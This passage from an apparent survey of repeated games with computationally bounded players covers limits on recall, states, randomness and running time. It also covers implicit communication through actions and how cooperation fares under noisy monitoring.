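In zero-sum games, Ehud Lehrer proved in 1988 that a longer recall gives a lasting advantage only if it is exponentially longer. Suppose the weaker player recalls n rounds and the stronger player m. If (ln m)/n tends to 0 as n grows, the weaker player secures at least the value in the limit. Neyman gives a proof that builds on the random-cycle defence. For matching pennies, it goes like this:

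1. The weaker player tosses a coin m² times before play and repeats the results forever.
2. The stronger player's strategy fits into a machine with 4ᵐ states. Such a machine carries only 2m bits from round to round, far too few to hold m² tosses.
3. The weaker player uses its last n moves to find its place in the cycle. This works if no stretch of n moves occurs twice in the cycle, and for large n a repeat is very unlikely.

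For example, suppose the weaker player remembers 200 rounds and the stronger player 1,000. The cycle then has a million tosses, and the chance that the same stretch of 200 tosses appears twice is less than 1 in 70 million. The stronger player can win at most about 0.05 per round.

Recall of n rounds also protects a player against an unlimited opponent for much longer than n states do. In a game much longer than n log n rounds, the opponent can predict an n-state machine almost perfectly. Neyman shows that a player with recall n is safe for a number of rounds exponential in n. For example, a player who recalls 100 rounds can toss a coin a trillion times in advance and play the results in order. The chance that some stretch of 100 moves occurs twice is less than 1 in 2 million, so the player can almost certainly work out each next move from the last 100.

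This protection ends once the game is much longer than 4ⁿ rounds. A player with recall n always makes the same move after the same n outcomes, which the opponent also sees. After seeing the player's move following one of the 4ⁿ possible sequences of outcomes, the opponent can predict the move whenever that sequence recurs. Peretz later gave a formula for the value of such games in the limit, based on the one-round game, the number of rounds and the players' recall.

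A player who recalls 100 rounds can reproduce a trillion coin tosses. The tosses are stored in the player's rule, which lists a move for every possible record of 100 rounds, and the length of that list doesn't count towards recall. A machine that plays the same sequence needs about a trillion states.

### When one more round of recall matters

Piccione and Rubinstein found an example in which a seller profits from the fact that one buyer can recall one more round than another, although Lehrer's theorem suggests that an extra round of recall is worth very little. Rubinstein retells the example in his survey.

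The seller sets a new price every day. The first buyer values the service at 6 and the second at 4, and each must spend 3 on the trip before learning the price. A buyer therefore makes the trip only if the service is worth at least 3 more than the price they expect. Buyers forecast the price by looking at what came next when the same run of recent prices occurred before. The first buyer uses the last three prices and the second uses the last four.

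With a constant price, the seller can earn at most 3 per day, by charging 3 and serving only the first buyer. A price of 1 attracts both but brings in only 2. The seller does better by repeating this 16-day cycle:

1, 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 5, 5.

The cycle is a De Bruijn sequence, meaning that every possible run of four prices occurs in it exactly once. The last four prices therefore determine the next one. For instance, 5, 5, 5, 5 is always followed by 1. But each run of three prices occurs twice, followed once by 5 and once by 1, so knowing only the last three prices doesn't help predict the next.

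| | Recall | Forecast | Makes the trip | Pays the seller per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First buyer | 3 prices | 3 every day | every day | 3 |
| Second buyer | 4 prices | always correct | on days when the price is 1 | 0.5 |

The seller earns 3.5 per day. If both buyers recalled three prices, the second buyer would stay at home and the seller would earn 3. If both recalled four, they would come only on cheap days and the seller would earn 1. To earn 3.5, the seller needs the buyer who values the service more to have the shorter recall.

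The first buyer is no worse off than with a constant price of 3, since the service is worth exactly the trip plus the average price. But if this buyer could remember one more price, they would gain 2 on every cheap day, or 1 per day on average.

This is consistent with Lehrer's theorem, in which the weaker player chooses a strategy that hides its moves. Here the buyers only forecast, and the seller designs a sequence that only the buyers with longer recall can predict. Rubinstein notes that the idea works for any two different levels of recall. However, the cycle doubles in length with each additional price recalled, so buyers who recalled 100 and 101 prices would face a cycle of about 10³⁰ days.

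### Unpredictability in bits

Strategic entropy directly measures a player's unpredictability, which limits on states and recall restrict only indirectly. Against a fixed opposing strategy, a player's mixed strategy gives each possible course of play some probability p. The uncertainty about the course of play is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible courses. A move decided by a fair coin toss adds one bit to this sum, and a foreseeable move adds none. Strategic entropy is the highest value of the sum across all the opponent's strategies.

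Neyman and Okada worked out what a player can guarantee in a long zero-sum game with at most γ bits of randomness per round on average. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman describe the result in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015). U(γ) is the highest payoff that the player can guarantee in a single round with a mixed action of at most γ bits. As the game gets longer, the guaranteed average payoff approaches (cav U)(γ), where cav U is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below U. Its graph is the line a string would follow if stretched tight over the graph of U.

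This second step is necessary because the player doesn't have to use the same amount of randomness in every round. Suppose a player in matching pennies has half a bit per round. Tossing a coin that lands heads 89% of the time uses about that much. If the player does this every round, an opponent who always bets on heads wins 89% of the time, and the player's average payoff is 0.11 − 0.89 = −0.78. If the player instead tosses a fair coin in every other round and shows heads in the rest, the average payoff is 0 in the rounds with a toss and −1 in the others, so the player loses only 0.5 per round.

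| Bits per round | Payoff if spread evenly, U(γ) | Payoff if concentrated, (cav U)(γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.37 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.78 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.97 | −0.9 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 |

In matching pennies, (cav U)(γ) = γ − 1, so the player's loss is proportional to the missing randomness. The loss is greater if the opponent decides how to spread the uncertainty. If a player repeats a random cycle of tosses and the opponent's machine can store half a bit per toss, the opponent can hold the player to −0.78, because storing approximate information about every toss is more effective than storing half of the tosses exactly.

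### Playing with too few coins

Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, show how an opponent with unlimited computing power can exploit a player who has too few coin tosses. Suppose the game has 1,000 rounds and the player has 500 coin tosses. The opponent knows how the player turns tosses into moves, but not how the coins landed. It lists all 2⁵⁰⁰ possible results and, in each round, predicts the move that most of the remaining results would lead to. After seeing the player's actual move, it crosses out the results that would have led to a different one.

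Suppose that in some round a share p of the coin results still possible lead to the same next move, with p at least one half. The opponent then expects to win 2p − 1 points and to learn H(p) bits about the coins, where H is the entropy function from the random-cycle formula. These two amounts add up to at least 1, so over 1,000 rounds they total at least 1,000. Since there are only 500 bits to learn, the opponent expects to win at least 500 points, or 0.5 per round.

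It follows that neither player can come within less than γ of a best reply in equilibrium unless both have enough coins for a share 1 − γ of the rounds. That many coins is also enough. The players toss coins until they have none left, then one always shows heads while the other alternates between heads and tails. Either player could win all the remaining rounds by deviating, but this would raise their average payoff by at most γ. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2019 version) studies such approximate equilibria for players with other random sources of limited entropy.

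Hubáček and colleagues prove that the same kind of shortage is costly in every zero-sum game that requires randomness. In other games, players may need very few coins. They give an example that adds two actions, Cooperate and Punish, to matching pennies:

- If both cooperate, each gets 3.
- A player who shows a coin to a cooperator gets 6, and the cooperator gets −3.
- A player whose opponent punishes gets at most −3.
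- If both show coins, the payoffs are those of matching pennies.

In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss a coin and get 0 on average. In a repeated game of any length, each can cooperate until the last round and toss one coin in that round. Taking the 6 early gains a player 3 points, but the opponent then punishes until the end, which loses the player at least 3. The threat works because the coin toss at the end is worth more than being punished. A zero-sum game has no such difference, because every equilibrium gives a player exactly the lowest payoff the opponent can force on them.

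Discounting also reduces the number of coin tosses a player needs. A formula of Budinich and Fortnow implies that if each round of delay reduces a payoff by 1%, a player in an endless game of matching pennies can toss coins for the first 917 rounds and play predictably afterwards with little loss. An opponent who wins every later round gains less than 0.01 points in total, compared with the 100 points at stake in the whole game. But if only the long-run average counts, no finite number of coin tosses protects a player.

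### Hiding from an opponent with limited time

An opponent can't check 2⁵⁰⁰ possible results in every round. If the opponent has to run in polynomial time, a player needs far fewer coin tosses because it can use a pseudorandom generator. This is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no polynomial-time program can reliably distinguish from coin tosses.

Budinich and Fortnow prove that, in a long enough game of repeated matching pennies, polynomial-time players can come extremely close to an equilibrium using a number of random coin flips equal to any small power of the number of rounds. With the power ½, this would be 1,000 flips for a million rounds. An opponent with unlimited computing power could still go through all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of flips and win an average of at least 0.999 per round.

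A fast opponent can't win noticeably more often than it loses against the generator. If it had a strategy that did, we could run that strategy against any sequence and check whether it won a certain round. It would win that round half the time against coin tosses and more often against the generator. This would be a fast test for telling the generator from coin tosses, and by definition no such test exists.

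The protection depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert and are also needed for pseudorandom generators. Hubáček and colleagues show that without one-way functions, a polynomial-time player could exploit every opponent whose supply of random coins grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This would hold in any zero-sum game where no action is always at least as good as the others. The player would play safe while a learning algorithm worked out the opponent's seed, and then use what the algorithm had learned to predict a move.

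However, their proof guarantees an advantage in only one round, so the average gain shrinks as the game gets longer. A player with unlimited computing power gains a fixed amount per round from an opponent who is short of randomness. Hubáček and colleagues left open whether a fast player could do the same.

A player with more running time than the opponent needs even fewer coins. Budinich and Fortnow show that, under a further assumption about hard problems, a number of coins proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds, T, can be enough. With M log₂ T coins, the player has only T^M possible seeds, and an opponent with enough time could try them all. The opponent's running time therefore has to stay below a fixed power of T, while the player may run its generator for time up to a higher power of T.

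### Finding an equilibrium with three or more players

Running time also limits players' ability to find an equilibrium. In repeated games this seems easy under the folk theorem, because players only need to agree on a cycle of actions and threaten to punish anyone who leaves it. There is a fast method based on this idea for two players.

Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007), in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game with three players is as hard as finding an equilibrium of a one-round game with two players. The two-player problem is complete for the complexity class PPAD. As Halpern explains in his survey, every finite game has an equilibrium, so the problem is probably easier than NP-complete ones, but computer scientists still believe that no fast method solves it.

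In the 2010 journal version, Borgs and colleagues turn any two-player game into a three-player game whose equilibria correspond to those of the original, even when the new game is repeated. They point out that, as a result, if a player's opponents in a game with three or more players all use the same efficient no-regret learning rule, using it too is not in general a best reply.

The difficulty arises when two players have to punish the third. In the three-player game from Neyman's survey, the punishers can hold their victim to a payoff of 5 if they randomise independently, but to 4 if they coordinate. A linear program quickly finds the best coordinated punishment, but to carry it out the punishers need to share random numbers that the victim doesn't know, even though the victim sees everything they do.

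Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, solve this with cryptography. With three players, their strategy works as follows:

1. All three repeat an agreed cycle of moves.
2. If one of them deviates, another plays out a public encryption key, with some moves standing for 0 and others for 1. The third uses this key to encrypt a random seed and plays out the result in the same way.
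3. The two punishers now share the seed. They use it to generate the same pseudorandom numbers and coordinate their punishment forever.

The deviator sees the key and the encrypted seed but can't decrypt the seed in polynomial time. If discounting is mild enough, these strategies form an approximate equilibrium, and a computer can find them in polynomial time.

Halpern and colleagues accept Borgs and colleagues' hardness proof but dispute what it implies. In Borgs and colleagues' model, a player who deviates can use unlimited computing power, and players can't remember calculations from earlier rounds. Halpern and colleagues argue that people care about finding equilibria quickly partly because they have computationally limited players in mind, so deviators should be limited too. They use a computational equilibrium, in which strategies and deviations must run in polynomial time. This restriction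 makes sense for players with similar resources, but a deviator with enough extra computing power could break the encryption the strategies use and escape most of the punishment.

The definition needs care even for equally limited players, because for every public key some short program contains the matching private key, although nobody may be able to find that program. When Halpern and colleagues require strategies to be nearly optimal after every history, they therefore make the players change keys regularly, so that knowing any one key gives little advantage.

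Trying to guess a key also gives a player a tiny chance of success, so strictly speaking it can be better than not trying. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pseudo-Nash equilibrium" to deal with this. It compares two strategies by which is more likely to have the higher average payoff over a limited number of plays. Guessing a key makes no difference in this comparison, since the player would almost certainly never see it succeed. But this remains true even when the prize for a successful guess is large enough to make guessing worthwhile on average.

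### When players pay for computation

Another approach is to let players compute as much as they like but reduce their payoffs according to the computation they use. Hubáček and colleagues recount that Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass studied such games. They found that rock-paper-scissors may have no equilibrium if randomising reduces a player's payoff, but that an equilibrium always exists if it doesn't.

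Whatever the opponent does, some fixed action earns at least as much as a random choice before costs. So if randomising costs more than playing a fixed action, neither player will randomise. But two fixed actions can't form an equilibrium either, because at least one player could switch to an action that wins.

This resembles Rubinstein's model, in which players remove a punishment state that their machines never use, giving the opponent a reason to defect. To save resources, players in both cases give up something that protects them only as long as the opponent believes they have it. Baskov's players also have their payoffs reduced by the machines they use, but choosing among machines at random doesn't reduce their payoffs further, so they can still protect themselves in zero-sum games.

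### Equal computing power without an equilibrium

Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, also study players who can't randomise. A classic theorem holds that rational people with the same initial beliefs don't trade just because they have different private information, and Li and Deng ask whether limits on computing power could create trade between AI agents. In their model, each player commits to a sequence of moves that repeats, and a player's computing power is the exact length its repeating sequence must have.

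In matching pennies, where a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, two players who repeat cycles of moves of the same length are never in equilibrium. One of them averages at most 1/2 and could win every round by switching to a cycle that beats the opponent's move for move.

If the lengths differ by one, the cycles keep shifting against each other. Suppose one player repeats heads, tails and the other repeats heads, tails, tails. Over six rounds, every move of the first cycle meets every move of the second exactly once, so the average payoffs depend only on how often each player shows heads or tails. Each player averages 1/2. Switching to always showing tails would raise the first player's average only to 2/3. With longer cycles, players can choose their shares of heads and tails more precisely, and the possible gain from switching tends to 0.

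Li and Deng prove that in every two-player game, players with nearly equal and growing computing power can approach an equilibrium if their cycle lengths always differ. If the lengths stay equal, this fails in some games, and the players keep adjusting endlessly. Li and Deng interpret this adjustment as a form of trade, so in their model equal rather than different computing power creates trade.

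If players may also use shorter cycles than their maximum, at least one of them can always gain 1/3 or more in matching pennies by changing strategy. The player with the longer cycle can match the length of the opponent's cycle and win every round, which gains more than 1/3 if that player was averaging less than 2/3. Otherwise, the opponent averages at most 1/3 and can get at least 2/3 by reversing every move. Li and Deng say there is no equilibrium because players are uncertain how much of its power the other will use, but their proof only requires each player to know the other's cycle.

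The result is therefore more about secrecy than computing power. If two players with equal cycle lengths chose their cycles by tossing coins in private, neither could gain by switching to another cycle. The model also has no goods or prices, so calling the adjustment "trade" is an interpretation.

### What each measure counts

The same strategy can look simple or complex depending on the measure. In the table below, each player draws any random moves before play begins, and recall covers both players' moves:

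| Strategy | States | Recall | Random bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlooking one defection, then punishing the second forever | 3 | unlimited | 0 |
| A random cycle of 1,000 coin tosses | about 1,000 | about 20 | 1,000 |
| A million pseudorandom moves from a seed of 1,000 bits | about 1,000,000 | about 40 | 1,000 |
| A million coin tosses | about 1,000,000 | about 40 | 1,000,000 |

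The last two rows differ only in their random bits. An unlimited opponent can predict nearly all of the pseudorandom moves and none of the coin tosses, but a polynomial-time opponent can't tell the two apart.

| Limit | What it counts | What it ignores | Results that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | the kinds of past that a player can tell apart | the information built into the machine's design | only an exponentially larger machine wins |
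| Recall | how far back a player looks | the length of the player's rule | players are safe from an unlimited opponent for exponentially many rounds |
| Strategic entropy | what the opponent can't foresee | the work of making or predicting the moves | missing randomness lowers the payoff in zero-sum games |
| Running time | the computing steps before each move | strategies that exist but that nobody can find | a short seed can replace many coins, and punishers can share a secret |
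| Price of computation | whatever the model charges for | any resource that is free | an equilibrium may not exist |

Cooperation in a game of known length requires a limit on the players' number of states or their recall. Limits on running time or randomness don't produce it, because a player can count 100 rounds with seven bits of memory and almost no time, and can defect in the last round without randomizing.

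Ben-Porath's conclusion that only an exponentially larger machine wins is especially sensitive to how we measure computing power. Counting states leaves out the 1,000 bits that a computer needs to store a random cycle of 1,000 tosses. If we count those bits, an opponent with only slightly more storage can record the cycle and win every round after that. The weaker player then has to use its 1,000 bits as the seed of a pseudorandom generator and rely on the opponent not having enough time to predict the output.

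## Limited messages and noisy observation

Two machines affect each other only through the actions they observe. An action earns a payoff now and can also give the other player information that is useful later. With two actions to choose from, a player can send at most one bit per round, and sending it may mean giving up the action with the higher immediate payoff. The results so far assume that players observe every action correctly.

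### Informing a partner through guesses

In *Optimal Use of Communication Resources*, Neyman, Gossner and Hernandez (2006) study a player who knows more than its partner and may have to accept a lower payoff to share what it knows. The paper builds on a guessing game they introduced in *Online Matching Pennies* (2003).

In each round, two partners simultaneously guess the result of a fair coin toss, and they win the round if both are right. One of them, the informed player, sees the whole sequence of tosses before play starts. The other sees only past tosses and guesses. They can agree on a plan in advance, but once the game begins they can communicate only through their guesses.

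If the informed player always guesses correctly, its guesses say nothing about future tosses, and the pair wins half the rounds. Finch (2014), in *Online Matching Coins*, describes two better plans:

1. The players divide the game into blocks of two rounds. In the first round of each block, the informed player's guess announces the second toss of the next block, and the partner makes that guess in both rounds of the next block. They always win the second round of a block and win the first by luck a quarter of the time, so they win 5/8 of all rounds.
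2. The players use blocks of three rounds. The informed player announces which side will come up more often in the next block, and the partner guesses that side three times. If one toss in the block goes the other way, the partner is bound to get it wrong, so the informed player uses that round to make the next announcement. If all three tosses agree, it gives up the third round for the announcement, though half the time the announcement happens to be the correct guess too. They win 17/24 of all rounds, or about 71%.

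The second plan does better because it mostly sends messages in rounds that the players would lose anyway.

### How much the guesses can carry

With longer blocks, the players can get as close as they like to winning 81% of the rounds, but no plan does better. To see why, write X for the toss in a round, A for the informed player's guess and B for the partner's guess. H(X, A | B) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about X and A once we know B. Cuff and Zhao (2011), in *Coordination using Implicit Communication*, give a short proof that works as follows:

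1. The tosses contain one bit of uncertainty per round. The informed player's guesses follow from the tosses, so tosses and guesses together also contain exactly one bit per round.
2. The partner bases each guess on earlier rounds only, so anyone who knows the history already knows B.
3. Knowing the whole history can't leave more uncertainty about X and A, on average, than knowing B alone. H(X, A | B) is therefore at least 1.

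For a general random state X instead of a coin, the same steps show that H(X, A | B) is at least H(X). We can rearrange this as

I(X; B) ≤ H(A | X, B),

where I(X; B) = H(X) − H(X | B) is the information that the partner's action contains about the current state. The right-hand side is the part of the informed player's action that neither the state nor the partner's action accounts for, and only this part can carry news about the future. Wittur (2018), in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources with Markovian Payoff Functions*, sums up the constraint by saying that the partner can't use more information than it receives.

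In the coin game, the toss and the informed player's guess can each agree or disagree with the partner's guess. The players win in only one of these four cases:

| Toss | Informed player's guess | Result | Share of rounds under the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| same as partner's guess | same as partner's guess | win | 81.1% |
| same as partner's guess | different | loss | 6.3% |
| different | same as partner's guess | loss | 6.3% |
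| different | different | loss | 6.3% |

If the players win a share v of the rounds, H(X, A | B) is largest when the three kinds of loss are equally common. It then equals h(v) + (1 − v) log₂ 3, where h is the entropy of a coin that comes up heads with probability v. The highest possible v therefore solves

h(v) + (1 − v) log₂ 3 = 1.

The solution is about 0.8107, which agrees with Finch's figure. Cuff and Zhao quote 0.82, but their own condition also gives 0.81.

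Under the best plan, each player guesses correctly in 87.4% of rounds. The informed player, who knows every toss, deliberately guesses wrong in about one round in eight. Its guesses give the partner 0.45 bits of information per round. About 0.13 bits come from rounds that the partner would have lost anyway, and the other 0.33 require giving up possible wins.

The informed player reaches this limit by using each long block to send an approximate description of the next block's tosses. The same problem arises when a large machine must summarise a random cycle of tosses in too few bits. With 0.45 bits per toss, even the best summary gets about 12.6% of them wrong.

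Cuff and Zhao also found that the players can do just as well if the partner never sees the tosses and learns the score only at the end. The partner only needs to see the informed player's past guesses, although the players need a different code.

Neyman and colleagues prove that, in a general model where the states are independent and the players share a payoff, the players can produce a long-run pattern of states and actions if and only if it satisfies the constraint. Wittur extends the approach to payoffs that depend on two successive rounds. The players then also have to plan ahead, because each action affects what later actions will earn.

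In another game that Finch describes, both partners have information to share. The coin has four equally likely sides, and each partner knows the answer to one of two yes-or-no questions that together identify the side. Without signalling, they can win at most half the rounds, for example by both betting that the two answers are the same. Since there are four possible guesses, each partner can use one guess to signal their answers for the next two rounds. They will probably lose the round in which they signal, but they are certain to win the next two. This plan wins about 69% of the rounds, and the best possible plan wins about 73%.

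### Messages through a noisy channel

A channel's capacity is the most information a sender can reliably transmit per use. If a player chooses between two actions each round and the partner misreads the choice with probability ε, the capacity is 1 − h(ε) bits per round. That is 0.92 bits at a 1% error rate and 0.53 bits at 10%.

Larrousse, Lasaulce and Bloch (2015), in *Coordination in Distributed Networks via Coded Actions with Application to Power Control*, extend the constraint to this case. If Y is what the partner sees of the action A, then I(X; B) can be no more than I(A; Y | X, B), the information about A that gets through. For the coin game, we can work out how much this lowers the limit:

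| Misread guesses | Capacity in bits per round | Rounds the players can win, at most |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.92 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.53 | 73% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |

A little noise does little harm here, because the players can choose a code that corrects most errors.

Larrousse and colleagues consider two radio transmitters. One knows how good the channels will be in later periods and encodes this in its power levels. The other decodes the message from the interference it measures, so the two coordinate without a separate link. Cuff and Zhao suggest that two automated trading systems could collude in a similar way, through the timing of their trades.

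### Coordinating in front of a third player

When two players want to punish a third, they often need to make matching random moves that the third can't predict. In the last section they did this with encryption, but they can also rely on what the third player forgets.

Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, use a three-player version of matching pennies. Two players, the punishers, each show heads or tails on a coin while the third, the target, names a side. The target loses 1 if both coins show that side. If the punishers toss their coins independently, the target averages −1/4. If their coins always match, with heads and tails equally likely, the target averages −1/2.

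A target who remembers the whole game can always get at least −1/4, because the punishers draw their strategies independently before play, which makes their next moves independent given the full history of play. But if the target has forgotten rounds that still affect the punishers' moves, those moves can match each other and still look random to the target.

In Neyman's earlier example, one punisher needed a much larger machine than the target. Neyman and Bavly (2014) show in *Online Concealed Correlation and Bounded Rationality* that strong players can also coordinate the moves of weak ones without an opponent of intermediate strength noticing, so some of the coordinating players may be weaker than the target.

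Peretz proved in *Correlation through bounded recall strategies* (2013) that the punishers may not need longer recall than their target. Two punishers who each recall k rounds can closely approximate a repeating cycle of 2k matching random moves. An observer who recalls fewer than 2k of their moves can't predict the next one. For any fixed multiple of k, there are games in which a target with that much recall can still be held almost to the payoff it would get against perfectly coordinated punishers. Peretz constructs these games by giving one punisher many copies of the same action, all with the same effect on payoffs, so that the punisher can send messages through its choice of copy.

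The target can also use its actions to send messages to itself. It remembers its own recent moves, so it can use them to record older information before forgetting it. But a move that records something useful may not be the best move for that round, and the punishers can see that move too.

Bavly and Peretz found a way for the target to use its longer recall without giving the punishers useful information. This puts an upper limit on how closely the punishers can coordinate. If each punisher recalls at most k rounds and the target recalls m, the punishers' moves share at most about 2 log₂ N × k/m bits per round, where N is the number of possible combinations of actions. In the three-player game, N is 8 and the limit is 6k/m bits. Perfect coordination takes one bit, so when recall is long, the target can get at least roughly these payoffs:

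| Target's recall | Bits the punishers can share per round | Target's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 6k | 1 | −0.50 |
| 60k | 0.1 | −0.34 |
| 600k | 0.01 | −0.28 |

If the target's recall grows faster than any multiple of the punishers' recall but slower than exponentially in it, the target's guaranteed payoff tends to −1/4. With exponentially longer recall, the target can predict their moves and get 0. The same result holds for machines, with the logarithm of the number of states in place of rounds of recall. The punishers therefore can't coordinate against a target whose number of states grows faster than any fixed power of theirs.

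### One misread move

Noise lowers the success rate only a little in the coin game, but between two machines that punish defection, a single misread action can change the rest of the game.

Suppose that in each round, each player independently has a small probability ε of misreading the opponent's action. Players don't see their payoffs until the game is over, so they can't tell when they have made a mistake. The table shows what happens to two pairs of cooperating players when the first player in each pair mistakes cooperation for defection in round 1. One pair uses tit-for-tat. The other uses the machine with the Showoff state, which we can call the punish-then-cooperate machine. It cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise.

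| Round | Tit-for-tat | Payoffs | Punish-then-cooperate | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | 3, 3 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 2 | D, C | 4, 0 | D, C | 4, 0 |
| 3 | C, D | 0, 4 | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 4 | D, C | 4, 0 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 5 | C, D | 0, 4 | C, C | 3, 3 |

The tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake either restores mutual cooperation or leads to mutual defection, depending on who makes it. In the long run, the four possible outcomes are equally common, and each player averages (3 + 1 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2.

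This average is the same for any error rate between 0 and 1. A lower error rate only delays the decline. If the players start by cooperating, each one's expected payoff in round t is

2 + (1 − 2ε)ᵗ⁻¹.

With errors in 1% of observations, each tit-for-tat player's expected payoff per round falls from 3 to about 2.13 after 100 rounds. With errors in 0.1%, the same fall takes 1,000 rounds. Over a 100-round game, each player can expect a total of about 243 points at the higher error rate and 291 at the lower one, compared with 300 without errors.

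Errors also stop tit-for-tat from being a best reply to itself. A player who always cooperates with a tit-for-tat opponent loses 3 points each time the opponent misreads a move, but the error causes no further defections. This player averages 3 − 3ε, far more than the 2 that tit-for-tat averages against itself. However, the opponent could then switch to defecting every time.

The punish-then-cooperate players recover after two bad rounds. Over those two rounds, the player who made the mistake gets a total of 5 points instead of 6, and the other player gets 1. Averaged over the two roles, a player therefore loses 3 points per mistake. There are 2ε mistakes per round, so each player averages about 3 − 6ε points per round, or 2.94 with an error rate of 1%.

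The machine also remains a best reply to itself in the long run if errors are rare. A player who sees an unexpected defection can't tell whether it has just misread a cooperative move or the opponent misread one a round earlier, and the two are equally likely. If the player has just misread a move, defecting next, as the machine's rules require, earns it 1 point less than cooperating. If the opponent misread one, defecting earns the player 3 points more, because the opponent will cooperate again only after it sees a defection.

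Grim does worst. One misread move makes a player defect forever, and the opponent soon does the same, so both average 1. All three strategies need only two states, so the difference in their payoffs comes from their transitions.

### Finite recall and noisy signals

Harold Cole and Narayana Kocherlakota showed in *Finite Memory and Imperfect Monitoring* (2005) that cooperation can collapse completely when players with finite recall see only noisy signals. In their model, both players see the same signals, base their actions on the last K of them, and must behave identically after every sequence of signals.

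An example with our payoffs shows how the collapse happens. After each round, both players see a signal that is either good or bad, and learn nothing else about what the other did. The signal is good with probability 90% if both cooperated, 50% if only one did, and 5% if neither did.

Suppose two records of K signals differ only in the oldest one. The players will forget that signal before the next round, so a good signal now brings the same future reward after either record. A player who cooperates loses 1 point but raises the chance of a good signal by 40 percentage points if the opponent cooperates and by 45 if the opponent defects. A reward large enough to justify cooperating with a cooperator therefore also justifies cooperating with a defector. For any given reward, there is only one equilibrium in which both players behave the same way.

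The players must therefore behave the same way after both records, so the oldest signal has no effect. They are then using only K − 1 signals, and we can repeat the argument until none are left. Players who ignore all signals have no reason to cooperate, so they always defect, however large K is and however patient they are.

With unlimited recall, the players can cooperate until the first bad signal and then defect forever. If each round of delay reduces a payoff by 10%, this is an equilibrium worth about 2.05 per round to each player. A machine needs only two states to play this strategy, so the collapse comes from limited recall and would not occur if each player could use such a machine.

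It also depends on requiring the players to behave identically. Suppose a good signal is worth 2.4 points more than a bad one. A player then gains 0.45 × 2.4 = 1.08 points by cooperating with a defector, which is more than the 1 point it gives up, but only 0.96 by cooperating with a cooperator. In equilibrium, either player can cooperate while the other defects. The players can use the oldest signal to decide which of them cooperates, so the argument for ignoring it no longer works.

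Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski (2009) concluded in *How Robust Is the Folk Theorem?* that this extra restriction caused the collapse. They proved a folk theorem for players with finite recall who see noisy public signals and may behave differently from each other. The signals must be informative enough to distinguish one player's deviations from the other's, and the single good-or-bad signal in our example is not. Their result also covers players who see slightly different signals, as long as those signals nearly always agree.

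George Mailath and Olszewski (2011), in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, showed that when players see each other's actions perfectly, the folk theorem still holds if players have finite recall and, in essence, each would strictly lose by departing from the equilibrium after any history. In general, the players' strategies also depend on the date, but they don't have to if players have enough actions to choose from. Because the incentives are strict, the equilibria survive when players see almost everything correctly and almost always see the same thing as each other.

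Finite recall can even help when players see slightly different things. If one of them misreads a signal, both eventually forget it and can agree again about what has happened. A grim player never forgets, so a disagreement can last forever. This is why Mailath and Stephen Morris found in earlier work that equilibria with finite recall and strict incentives remain equilibria when small private errors are introduced, while those with unlimited recall typically don't.

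Short recall isn't enough without strict incentives. Tit-for-tat depends only on the previous round, but once defections start to alternate, a patient player would do better to cooperate twice in a row. The punish-then-cooperate machine also depends only on the previous round, and its incentives are strict in our game if payoffs lose less than half their value with each round of delay.

| Work | What players see | Main conditions | Cooperation |
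|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and Kocherlakota | the same noisy signals | finite recall, identical behaviour | can be impossible |
| Hörner and Olszewski | the same noisy signals, or nearly the same | finite recall, signals that distinguish the players' deviations | possible for patient players |
| Mailath and Olszewski | actions, perfectly or almost perfectly | finite recall, strict incentives, the date or many actions | possible for patient players |

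### Noise when every state is in use

Neyman showed that players can cooperate in a long game of known length if they use up the states they would need to count the rounds. Mor and Rosenschein, in *Time and the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, object that this play is "highly non-robust and will collapse in the presence of noise".

We can test this on the earlier example with 10,000 rounds, a million states and exchanged cards. Suppose each player misreads one action in 1,000 and punishes any unexpected move for the rest of the game. The first mistake comes after about 500 rounds on average, so the players will probably spend most of the game defecting. If each misreads only one action in a million, they have a 98% chance of finishing without a mistake.

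Noise this rare hardly affects the players' reasons to follow the plan, because giving up cards to make room for counting still risks far more than it gains. But one mistake sets off endless punishment. For any fixed error rate, a mistake becomes almost certain as the game gets longer, and Neyman's theorem is about very long games. The objection is therefore serious unless errors are so rare that the whole game will probably pass without one.

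The players could shorten their punishments, but they would have to remember the opponent's card in the meantime. With 1,024 cards, even one extra round of punishment takes about 1,024 more states if each card needs its own state. The machines in the example have fewer than 600 to spare. The players could use fewer cards to make room, but they would also need a way to get back in step when only one of them thinks something has gone wrong. Neyman's theorem assumes perfect observation, so it doesn't show whether they could do all this and still have too few states left to count the rounds.

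Mor and Rosenschein propose a limit on time instead. Their game lasts a fixed number of clock ticks, and a player who checks whether the end is near uses up a tick without making a move. With our payoffs and 100 ticks, two grim players get 300 points each. A player who pauses at tick 99 to check the count gets nothing for that tick, and the opponent treats the pause as a betrayal. The player then gets 1 point at tick 100 and finishes with 295. A limit on running time can therefore sustain cooperation in a game of known length if counting takes long enough to make a player miss a round.

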